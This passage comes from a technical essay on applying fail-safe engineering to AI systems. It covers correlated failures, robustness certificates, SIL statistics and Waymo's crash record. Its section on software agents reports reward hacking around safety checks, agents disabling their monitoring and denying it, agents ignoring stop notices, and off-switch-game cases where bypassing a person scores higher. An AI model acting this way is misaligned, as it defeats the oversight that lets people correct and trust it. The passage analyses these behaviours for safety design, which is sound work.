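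*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option. The weaker models may also have lowered the result, since their votes counted as much as the best model's.

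Testing models in pairs isn't enough to predict how a larger group will fail. For example, suppose three detectors receive four equally common kinds of input. All three fail on the first kind, and a different one fails on each of the other kinds. Each detector then fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected of independent detectors.

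Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often all the models in a group fail together. In a test of 67 models, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as often as a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicts. A vote among these models could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would have counted against every model.

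Choosing models from different families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues used signals from inside the models to study how often two models accept the same false claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models were wrong so often that many of their errors would have coincided anyway.

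Diversity matters more when errors are rare, because almost all joint failures then come from the correlation between detectors. For two detectors that each fail on 1 input in 1,000, the same reduction in correlation would cut joint failures by just over a quarter. Joint failures would still be about 260 times as common as they would be if the detectors failed independently.

These figures come from exam questions, so they can't be applied directly to cameras viewing road scenes. But networks trained on similar pictures can have the same gaps, and attackers can exploit weaknesses the networks share. An image altered to mislead one network often misleads others too, including some the attacker has never examined.

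The weighted sum described earlier helps explain this transfer. There, a carefully chosen change of 0.01 to each of a million pixels raised the detector's score by 10. Suppose a second detector has weights of the same size, and 60% of them have the same sign as the first detector's. The same change pushes its score up at 60% of the pixels and down at 40%, for a net rise of 2. An attack on one detector can therefore affect another that is only slightly similar.

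### Which kinds of diversity help

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists eight ways to make redundant AI components different from each other. It doesn't give evidence for each, and the support for them varies.

| What differs | How well supported |
|---|---|
| Teams | Weak on its own. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still shared many faults. |
| Labelling rules | Plausible for disputed cases, such as a child on a scooter, but new rules don't supply missing pictures. |
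| Problem formulation | Promising. A program that looks for any obstacle doesn't have to recognise a wheelchair user. |
| Training data | Plausible if the data really have different gaps, which different suppliers don't guarantee. |
| Computer hardware | Established in aircraft, but it protects against faulty processors, not wrong learning. |
| Sensors | The strongest candidate, for the reasons below. |
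| Self-checks | Depends on the check. A test for contradictions can't catch an answer that is wrong but consistent. |
| AI technology | Small benefit. Kim and colleagues found somewhat less agreement on wrong answers between different architectures. |

The theory favours methods that find different inputs difficult. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods, and found that such diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the failure rates of methods A and B on each input, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

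$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{average of } \theta_A)(\text{average of } \theta_B) + \text{covariance of } \theta_A \text{ and } \theta_B.$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two systems can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose a camera system fails only in the darkest 1% of conditions and a lidar system only in the foggiest 1%, each on 10% of inputs in those conditions. If darkness and fog occur independently, both systems fail on 1 input in a million. If the darkest conditions are never the foggiest, the systems never fail together. But if the same 1% of conditions are both darkest and foggiest, both systems fail on 1 input in 10,000, as in the earlier example.

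Using different kinds of sensors is the best candidate for reducing joint failures because they have different physical weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues describe the widespread practice of fitting aircraft with instruments that use different physical principles to estimate speed or altitude. This is good evidence that engineers find the approach useful, but it doesn't show how much different sensors reduce joint failures between learned systems.

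Different sensors also need separate processing to provide redundancy. Uber's test car in Tempe had three kinds of sensor, but one system combined their data and misclassified the woman the car struck. The car was a Volvo with a factory braking system that had its own radar and software. Uber had switched that system off, but it avoided her in most simulations of the crash. A second sensor that feeds the same network would protect against a dirty lens, but not necessarily against a gap in what the network has learned.

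Diversity can also have drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against developing diverse versions of the software for its 777 because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which would affect every version. Airbus did use diverse software, though regulators did not rely on it when they certified the aircraft.

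The Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests that developers use simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. A simulation can find some, but it covers only the conditions built into it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers can still claim a benefit from redundancy, but they shouldn't simply multiply the failure rates.

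### From a beam to a learned model

If a beam can bear 20 tonnes and its designers expect a load of 10, it has a safety factor of 2 and a margin of 10 tonnes. The margin works because a beam that holds 20 tonnes will also hold any smaller load, and a little more load bends it a little more. One test therefore covers a range of loads.

Varshney proposes a counterpart for learned models. Let $\theta$ now stand for whatever the developers don't know about the conditions of use, such as how often it will snow. $R(h,\theta)$ is the average loss of model $h$ under those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest loss that any available model could achieve if the developers knew $\theta$. They then choose the model that minimises the worst ratio or the worst difference:

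$$\min_h \max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_h \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big).$$

Suppose the best possible detector misses 0.1% of people in dry weather and 1% in snow. The developers can choose between two models.

| | Misses in dry weather | Misses in snow | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 5% | 5 | 4 percentage points |
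| Model B | 0.3% | 2% | 3 | 1 percentage point |

Both formulas favour model B. If it snows on 1 day in 100, ordinary training would favour model A, which misses an average of 0.15% of people, compared with 0.32% for model B. The developers accept more misses on ordinary days in return for protection against a bad winter.

This is a useful reserve, but it differs from a beam's in two ways. The developers choose which conditions $\theta$ includes, and if they leave out fog, the formula provides no reserve for it. The formula also compares a model with the best available one, not with what is safe. If even the best model misses 40% of people in fog, a model that matches it has a perfect ratio of 1 and is still dangerous.

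Mohseni and colleagues define a model's safety margin as the difference between its performance on the training set and its performance in operation. Developers can't know this difference in advance, whereas an engineer can learn how much load a beam will bear by testing a sample until it breaks.

### Why tiny changes break the analogy

A model's average performance can decline gradually, much as a beam bends. In the experiment by Guérin and colleagues described earlier, accuracy fell step by step as photos became brighter. Developers can measure such a decline and avoid using the model in conditions where it does badly. But the model's answer for a particular image may still change abruptly.

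For example, suppose the million-pixel detector's score for a person is 5 above its threshold. A random change of 0.01 per pixel typically moves the score by 0.01, so the detector seems to have a 500-fold safety margin. But a carefully chosen change of 0.005 per pixel lowers the score by 5, which uses up the whole margin. A beam would be equally hard to trust if it could hold 5 tonnes placed in most positions but broke under 5 kilograms placed in one particular arrangement.

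Mohseni and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation as a matter of security, not safety. This is reasonable if nobody has access to the camera's view and the worst pattern rarely occurs by chance. But natural changes aren't independent from pixel to pixel. Low sun brightens a whole region at once, so a test with random noise may not show how the detector responds to glare.

### What certified robustness guarantees

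Some methods prove that a network's answer can't change as long as the input stays within given bounds. This is the closest equivalent to a beam's rated load. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition notes that extending these proofs to large networks "remains a challenge". It also mentions randomised smoothing, which makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and combines the network's answers.

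If the network gives a certain answer on at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, the combined answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image.

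On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $p$ is 99%. Then $R$ is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a change is spread evenly over all of them, the guarantee covers about 0.0015 per value, which is less than half of one step on the usual 256-level scale. A small piece of tape that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 in all three colours has a size of 8.7, about 15 times $R$.

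The guarantee also takes computing time. To be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 99%, the developers need the same answer on 688 noisy copies in a row. If each copy takes 10 milliseconds and the computer handles them one after another, a car doing 120 km/h travels about 230 metres before the computer finishes. Parallel processing can shorten this time considerably. More noise increases $\sigma$ but hides details that the network may need, so accuracy and $p$ can fall.

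Even a perfect certificate guarantees only that small changes to an image won't change the network's answer, which may still be wrong. If the network misses a wheelchair user in one image, the certificate may guarantee that it will also miss them in every slightly different image.

### Margins around the learned component

Classical margins still work for physical quantities, even in a system with a learned component. In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop, and its designers might require 60. The extra 10 metres are enough if the brakes take 1 second to respond instead of 0.5, if they slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 5, or if the detector reports a stationary obstacle half a second late. The designers don't have to know which of these problems will occur, just as a beam's designers don't have to know why the load is heavier than expected.

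Extra distance never makes stopping harder, so a test at 60 metres also covers 70. Designers can add a similar margin by lowering the speed or moving a robot's light curtain further from its arm. These margins help when a detector is slow or slightly inaccurate. If the detector never reports a person, the car won't brake, however much distance it has.

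## Software agents that respond to their own safeguards

The fourth condition of fail-safe design excludes cases where two detectors fail together because they share a weakness. It also excludes cases where a safeguard fails because of what it guards. Boiler makers can mostly ignore this second problem, since a boiler doesn't behave differently because it has a safety valve. But people do respond to safeguards. For example, a worker paid by the piece might tape down the cover switch on a cutting machine to avoid waiting for the blade to stop.

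Software agents can also respond to safeguards. These programs, now usually built around a language model, pursue a goal through a series of actions such as running commands, editing files or making payments.

### How a check becomes an obstacle

The simplest mechanism is reward hacking, as with the camera that scores well by following the same few people. Suppose developers train an agent by trial and error and give it 10 points for each finished job, but a safety check halts one job in five, so the agent averages 8 points per job. Any behaviour that triggers the check less often raises the average, so training reinforces it. The score is the same whether the agent has learned to avoid dangerous actions or only to avoid the check.

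The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 suggests two remedies. An independent system can verify the main system's claimed rewards and learn to counter its exploits. Or developers can train a separate reward function beforehand, based only on the desired outcome. The first remedy adds another learned component with its own errors, and the second requires someone to describe the outcome well enough.

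In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would score higher by leaving its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action, and only a person knows what the action is worth to them. The robot's goal is to maximise that worth. It has three options:

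1. It can bypass the person and act at once.
2. It can propose the action and wait. The person then allows it or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better with a working off switch because the person's decision provides information about whether the action is good.

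Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision in a share $e$ of cases, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e.$$

If the person errs in 10% of cases, the robot scores 5 by waiting for their decision. At 40%, it scores 2 by waiting, the same as by acting at once. Above 40%, it scores higher by bypassing the person.

More generally, if the action is good with probability $p$ of at least one half, and the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better only if $e < 1-p$, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is justifiably 99% sure scores higher by bypassing anyone who errs in more than 1% of cases. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, the same robot should wait for anyone who errs in less than about 9% of cases. A robot that is completely certain never gains by waiting, and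 it loses if the person ever makes a mistake.

A machine is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a safety engineer needs the switch to work even when the machine wrongly classifies someone as unfit to use it.

### What the result depends on

The off-switch game assumes that the robot aims to benefit the person but is unsure what that requires. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn a person's preferences from their choices, which could include mistakes. They again found that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

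Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and does not regard being stopped as a useful correction. If such an agent earns a point per finished report, a 5% chance of being stopped lowers its expected points by 5% with no benefit to it. The same holds for almost any goal, including many harmless ones. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such agents are.

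Whether the robot should wait for the person also depends on how much it loses by waiting. In the worked game, if a delay loses more than 4 points, perhaps because a seller withdraws an offer, the robot does better by acting at once, even when the person is never wrong.

The original game further assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, an agent has some code that may delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

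| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The agent scores higher by sometimes bypassing the user, even though the user reasons perfectly and shares its goal.

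The conflict disappears if either the agent or the overseer can tell the other everything they know. However, Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can make an agent defer less often than no communication. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a short status message for the overseer will help.

All these results describe which choice earns the highest score. Developers don't build today's agents to solve this game, so researchers need experiments to find out whether an agent stops when told to.

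### Measuring whether an agent stops

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to run a routine check of a server's disk space, memory and load. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to stop issuing commands. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, kept going in all 40 trials, running about 2.5 more commands on average. When the notice appeared in a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time, but only after finishing the job.

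Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, stopping in 16 of 20 trials on the same task. These are older models, and the commands only read information, so carrying on did no damage. The trials also don't show that any model treated the notice as a threat to its goal. A strong trained habit of finishing tasks would explain the result equally well, though the reason makes little difference to an operator whose agent won't stop.

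Munirathinam then moved the stop outside the model, to a separate program that scanned everything the agent's tools returned and ended the run as soon as the notice appeared. The program stopped all 120 trials with a notice, across six models, and none of the 60 trials without one. On the same task, only 28 of 120 agents stopped when they had to decide for themselves. The perfect score is not very impressive because the program can hardly fail once the notice reaches it, but engineers value fuses for the same reliability.

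*When Users Change Their Mind* tests a different kind of interruption. In this 2026 benchmark, a user adds to, revises or withdraws part of a request while an agent is working on a website, and the agent has to continue with the changed task. An agent could do well on this test and still ignore an order to stop altogether.

### What a safe state is for a software agent

Even a stop that always works may not leave things safe, because a safe state is a condition of the files, accounts or equipment that the agent works on. Suppose an agent moves €1,000 by withdrawing it from one account and then paying it into another. If someone cuts the power between the two steps, the money is in neither account. A bank's database avoids this by grouping the steps into a transaction, so both take effect or neither does. But an agent's job may span several companies' systems that have no such arrangement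 with each other.

The options after a stop depend on which actions the agent has already taken. *Revisable by Design* (2026) and *Task-State Governance* (2026) both sort actions by whether anyone can undo them, roughly as follows.

| Kind of action | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a log | None needed |
| Reversible | Renaming a file | Restore the old name |
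| Compensable | Sending a mistaken notification | Send a correction |
| Irreversible | Deleting an account's archive | None |

Rollback combines these remedies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint and compensating for what it has done since. Some systems described in *POLAR* (2026) prepare a compensating action for each step in advance and run these actions in reverse order after a failure. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't rent a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The airline may keep a fee, so compensation can at best reach an acceptable state rather than restore the original one.

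A rollback can also cause harm. Suppose an agent orders a payment and the connection drops before the bank confirms it. If the agent returns to a checkpoint and tries again, it may pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a retry as safe only when there is evidence that the first attempt didn't go through, or that the service will ignore a duplicate or handle it harmlessly. The restored agent may also word its request slightly differently, and the server can then process it as a new one.

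The agent's own memory seems easier to restore, and *Revisable by Design* treats it as something developers can always cut back to an earlier point. However, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 25 of 63 audited cases, calculations left on the server from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

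According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. For most agents, safeguards therefore need to prevent irreversible mistakes before the agent acts. One way is to ask a person first. Another is to hold outgoing actions in a buffer until they are validated, which reduced irreversible mistakes in work cited by *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

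*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring agents on whether they wait for confirmation before high-impact or irreversible actions. An agent that scores below 80% can get no more than 1 out of 4 for oversight. That threshold is lenient by the standards of functional safety. If the score is the share of such actions for which the agent waits, an agent that takes 50 of them a month could take ten without waiting and still score 80%. Even the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 requires a function that acts on demand to work more than nine times in ten.

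A forced stop can also prevent an agent from reaching a safe state. Under Munirathinam's proposed standard, an agent that receives a stop notice should complete only the smallest step needed to leave the system in a safe state. The separate program that ended every run gave the agents no chance to do this. An operator could instead send a stop request first, then cut the agent off a few seconds later if it is still running. Factory robots often stop in a similar way, with the controller braking the arm before a relay removes the power. But an agent can do more damage in those few seconds, so the operator has to decide whether that risk is worse than the risk of stopping it abruptly.

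### Limits outside the agent's reach

Putting the safeguard where the agent can't affect it is a good reply to the worry about agents that work around their safeguards. Clark's argument supports this. An agent with a settled goal may benefit from weaker oversight, but it has an incentive to act only if some available action would weaken oversight without unacceptable drawbacks. Without such an action, the agent has no more incentive to weaken oversight than the boiler does. TR 5469 mentions a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, as one way to separate AI from a safety function.

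Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies and has its bank refuse any payment above €500. The agent may split a €2,000 order into four payments, perhaps just because the first attempt failed. A €500 limit on total daily payments would prevent this. The company could then lose at most €500 a day through the agent's payments, whatever the reason for them, and could work this out without knowing anything about the model. However, the agent couldn't place a legitimate €2,000 order without a person's help.

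Requiring human confirmation has a similar drawback. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, the checks would take 50 hours. If only 20 of the actions are irreversible, checking just those takes one hour, but the system needs a way to identify them. A simple rule can hold every deletion for review, including thousands of worthless temporary files. A learned model could distinguish those files from the only copy of a contract, but it might misclassify a file without any warning.

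Designers could instead try to make the agent less certain, so that it defers more readily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to stop but also produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Limits imposed from outside the agent are not yet routine in critical systems. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It reports inadequate human oversight and little integration of monitoring during operation in all four fields.

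Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, discuss an agent that watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen, alerts an operator and starts the ventilation. They propose a two-layer monitor. One layer flags unfamiliar inputs, and the other shows the operator what is happening inside the agent, so that the operator can decide whether to trigger a fallback. The proposal is conceptual. It measures reliability by the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, so an agent that finished its task after interfering with a safeguard could still count as reliable. Flehmig and colleagues recognise that an agent's chosen method may conflict with human values, but they treat this as a broader safety matter.

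A conventional gas detector could start the ventilation and close the hydrogen supply by itself, with no connection through which the agent could overrule it. The agent could still give earlier warnings. The detector works as a safeguard because a sensor can measure hydrogen in the air. If an agent's job is to advise the operator, a limit can control how many messages it sends and to whom, but not whether the advice is right.

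## Whether the remaining risk can be measured

The last condition of fail-safe design is that engineers can estimate the rate of dangerous failure that remains with all the safeguards in place. The manufacturer of a hydrogen detector can state how often it is likely to miss a leak, but nobody can give a comparable figure for the agent that advises the ship's operator.

### Adding up the parts

IEC 61508 sets the target for a safety function as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). If the machine needs the function continuously or more than once a year, the level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. If it needs the function less often, the level limits the share of occasions on which the function fails.

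| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per occasion |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The SIL 2 limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. To check a design without waiting that long, engineers add up the hourly dangerous failure rates of the parts in the chain and compare the total with the limit, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains.

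For the blade under the hinged cover, the dangerous failures per hour might be $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the cover switch, $0.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the controller, $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the relay and $1 \times 10^{-7}$ for the brake. The total is $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is within SIL 2. The rates can be added because the blade keeps turning if any one of these parts fails, and failures this rare hardly ever coincide. The manufacturer can measure the switch's rate by running a few hundred switches until they wear out. That rate then applies in any machine that keeps the switch within its rated load and temperature.

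Fail-safe design directly affects this assessment. Pilz's *IEC 62061– Safety integrity level (SIL)* describes a related machinery standard that also considers a part's safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that either leave the machine safe or trigger a diagnostic. For a part without a back-up, designers can claim no more than SIL 1 if the fraction is between 60% and 90%, but they can claim SIL 3 if it is at least 99%. To calculate the fraction for a pedestrian detector, engineers would need to know how often it fails silently.

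The sum of component failure rates covers only wear and breakage. The process that IEC 61508 prescribes to prevent design mistakes gets stricter at each higher safety integrity level, but it only works if engineers can analyse the software.

### A rate that depends on the surroundings

A cover switch fails at much the same rate in Oslo and Madrid, but a pedestrian detector may not. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines the failure rate over the system and its inputs together. In simplified form,

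$$\text{failure rate} = P(i_1)F(i_1) + P(i_2)F(i_2) + \dots$$

$P(i)$ is the probability that the system receives input $i$ in operation, and $F(i)$ is 1 if the system breaks its safety requirement on that input and 0 if it doesn't. Training determines much of $F$, but $P$ depends on where people use the system.

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people on foot and 20% of wheelchair users. On a street where 1 pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, it misses about 0.12% of pedestrians. Outside a rehabilitation clinic, where 1 in 20 does, it misses about 1.1%, roughly nine times the rate. The same network has a different failure rate in each place, so its maker can't print a single rate on the data sheet.

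Burton says that nobody can fully characterise $P$ for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured rate is an approximation. $F$ is also difficult to characterise, because "detect a pedestrian in the road" has to become a requirement that specifies how far away the pedestrian may be, how much of them may be hidden, and how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate.

Engineers can't convert a detector's accuracy into an hourly rate of dangerous failures without knowing what share of its errors are dangerous. A detector that processes ten frames a second and is right on 99.99% of them makes 3.6 errors an hour. If every error were dangerous, the detector would fall far short of SIL 1. It could meet SIL 3 only if no more than about 1 in 36 million of its errors were dangerous, and an accuracy test doesn't measure that share.

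### How long a test has to be

Engineers can instead run the whole machine in realistic conditions and count its dangerous failures. If it fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This chance falls to 5% when $\lambda n$ is 3.0, so after $n$ hours without a failure,

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{n} \quad\text{with 95% confidence.}$$

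Under the statistical rule of three, a machine's makers need 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show that it has fewer than one in 100 million hours, the threshold for SIL 4. A single machine would have to run for 34,000 years.

| To demonstrate | Failure-free hours | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
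| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

One failure during testing raises the requirement for SIL 4 from 300 million hours to about 474 million. The higher figure applies only if the developers leave the fault in place, because correcting it would change the machine they were testing.

Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that test times like these make it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software statistically. They also considered reliability growth models, in which developers fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. These models required too much testing as well.

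Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test says about the future. If someone starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running without failure for the next 1,000, and only a 1% chance for the next 99,000. To claim much higher reliability, engineers need good reasons to trust the program before the test begins. A proof or a very simple design might provide those reasons, but a network with millions of weights has neither.

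*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating a rate that low to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Test driving before release could not provide that evidence in any reasonable time.

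### Whether past tests still apply

All these calculations assume that the machine will meet the same conditions in service as in the test. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 calls this a "key assumption" of statistical evaluation. Developers can calculate a confidence interval for the maximum error on a given mix of inputs, but this does not give them a hard upper bound. If a car drives 3 million hours in dry weather without a dangerous failure, the rule of three gives it SIL 2 only for dry weather.

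Overrepresenting rare, high-impact events also makes testing more efficient. Testers could show the detector 10,000 people on foot and 10,000 wheelchair users, measure its error rate for each group, and weight the two rates by how common the groups are. But the same test results give an overall error rate of 0.12% on one street and 1.1% on another, so the testers still have to find out who uses each street. Ladkin calls the use of statistical techniques to evaluate safety-related software "controversial", although they are often the only techniques available for a network that nobody can analyse.

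A software update is a separate problem because it changes $F$, and the hours logged before the update measured the old version's behaviour. TR 5469 warns that when a model keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what engineers rigorously tested, which undermines the verification. On the strictest view, each release resets the count of failure-free hours to zero. A fleet of 1,000 machines needs 3.4 years to demonstrate SIL 3, so on that view it could never do so with monthly releases.

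That view is probably too strict for a small correction that leaves most of the software unchanged. Developers can replay recorded trips through the old and new versions and check every case where the outputs differ. But even a small amount of retraining may change a network's outputs for inputs that aren't in the recordings, so developers have to judge how much of the old evidence to keep.

### Waymo's crash record

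Waymo's cars have now nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's minimum mileage. According to Waymo's published safety data, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and crashed much less often than people do.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
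| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It counts every crash in which its car makes contact, whoever is at fault.

People don't report all their crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two benchmarks, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

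Chance can't explain the difference either. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures imply about 3 instead of 58, and the interval is roughly 85% to 99%.

The data can't yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. A fleet only as safe as that average would have a 5% chance of driving that far with no deaths and a 21% chance of doing so with at most one.

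The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so some critics may consider it too easy. An insurance study partly addresses this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern driver assistance.

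*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also provides independent support, from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

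The results varied between cities. In San Francisco, Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, and in Austin it had 4% more, though on a small sample. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but they can't show how often any company's cars crash.

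Waymo's figures are good evidence that its service has injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same streets. They measure the combined effect of the neural networks, conventional software, remote staff and streets, which could not have been calculated by adding up the failure rates of individual components.

They are still a long way from the figures in IEC 61508. If the cars averaged 15 mph, they drove the 271.3 million miles in about 18 million hours. By the rule of three, a dangerous failure that never happened in that time could still happen as often as once every 6 million hours, which is enough for SIL 2 but not SIL 3. The standard sets its levels for individual safety functions, so a crash rate for a whole service isn't directly comparable, but the example shows that even a very large fleet provides little evidence about the rarest failures.

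Waymo also pools the results of all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few crashes for a comparison. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks. At the pooled rate, each release would have about 16 injury crashes, compared with 90 at the human rate, so a return to human performance would be obvious. But each release would average only about 0.3 serious crashes. Even if a bad release tripled that, the average would still be below one, and Waymo might well see nothing unusual before the next release.

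### The freeway suspension

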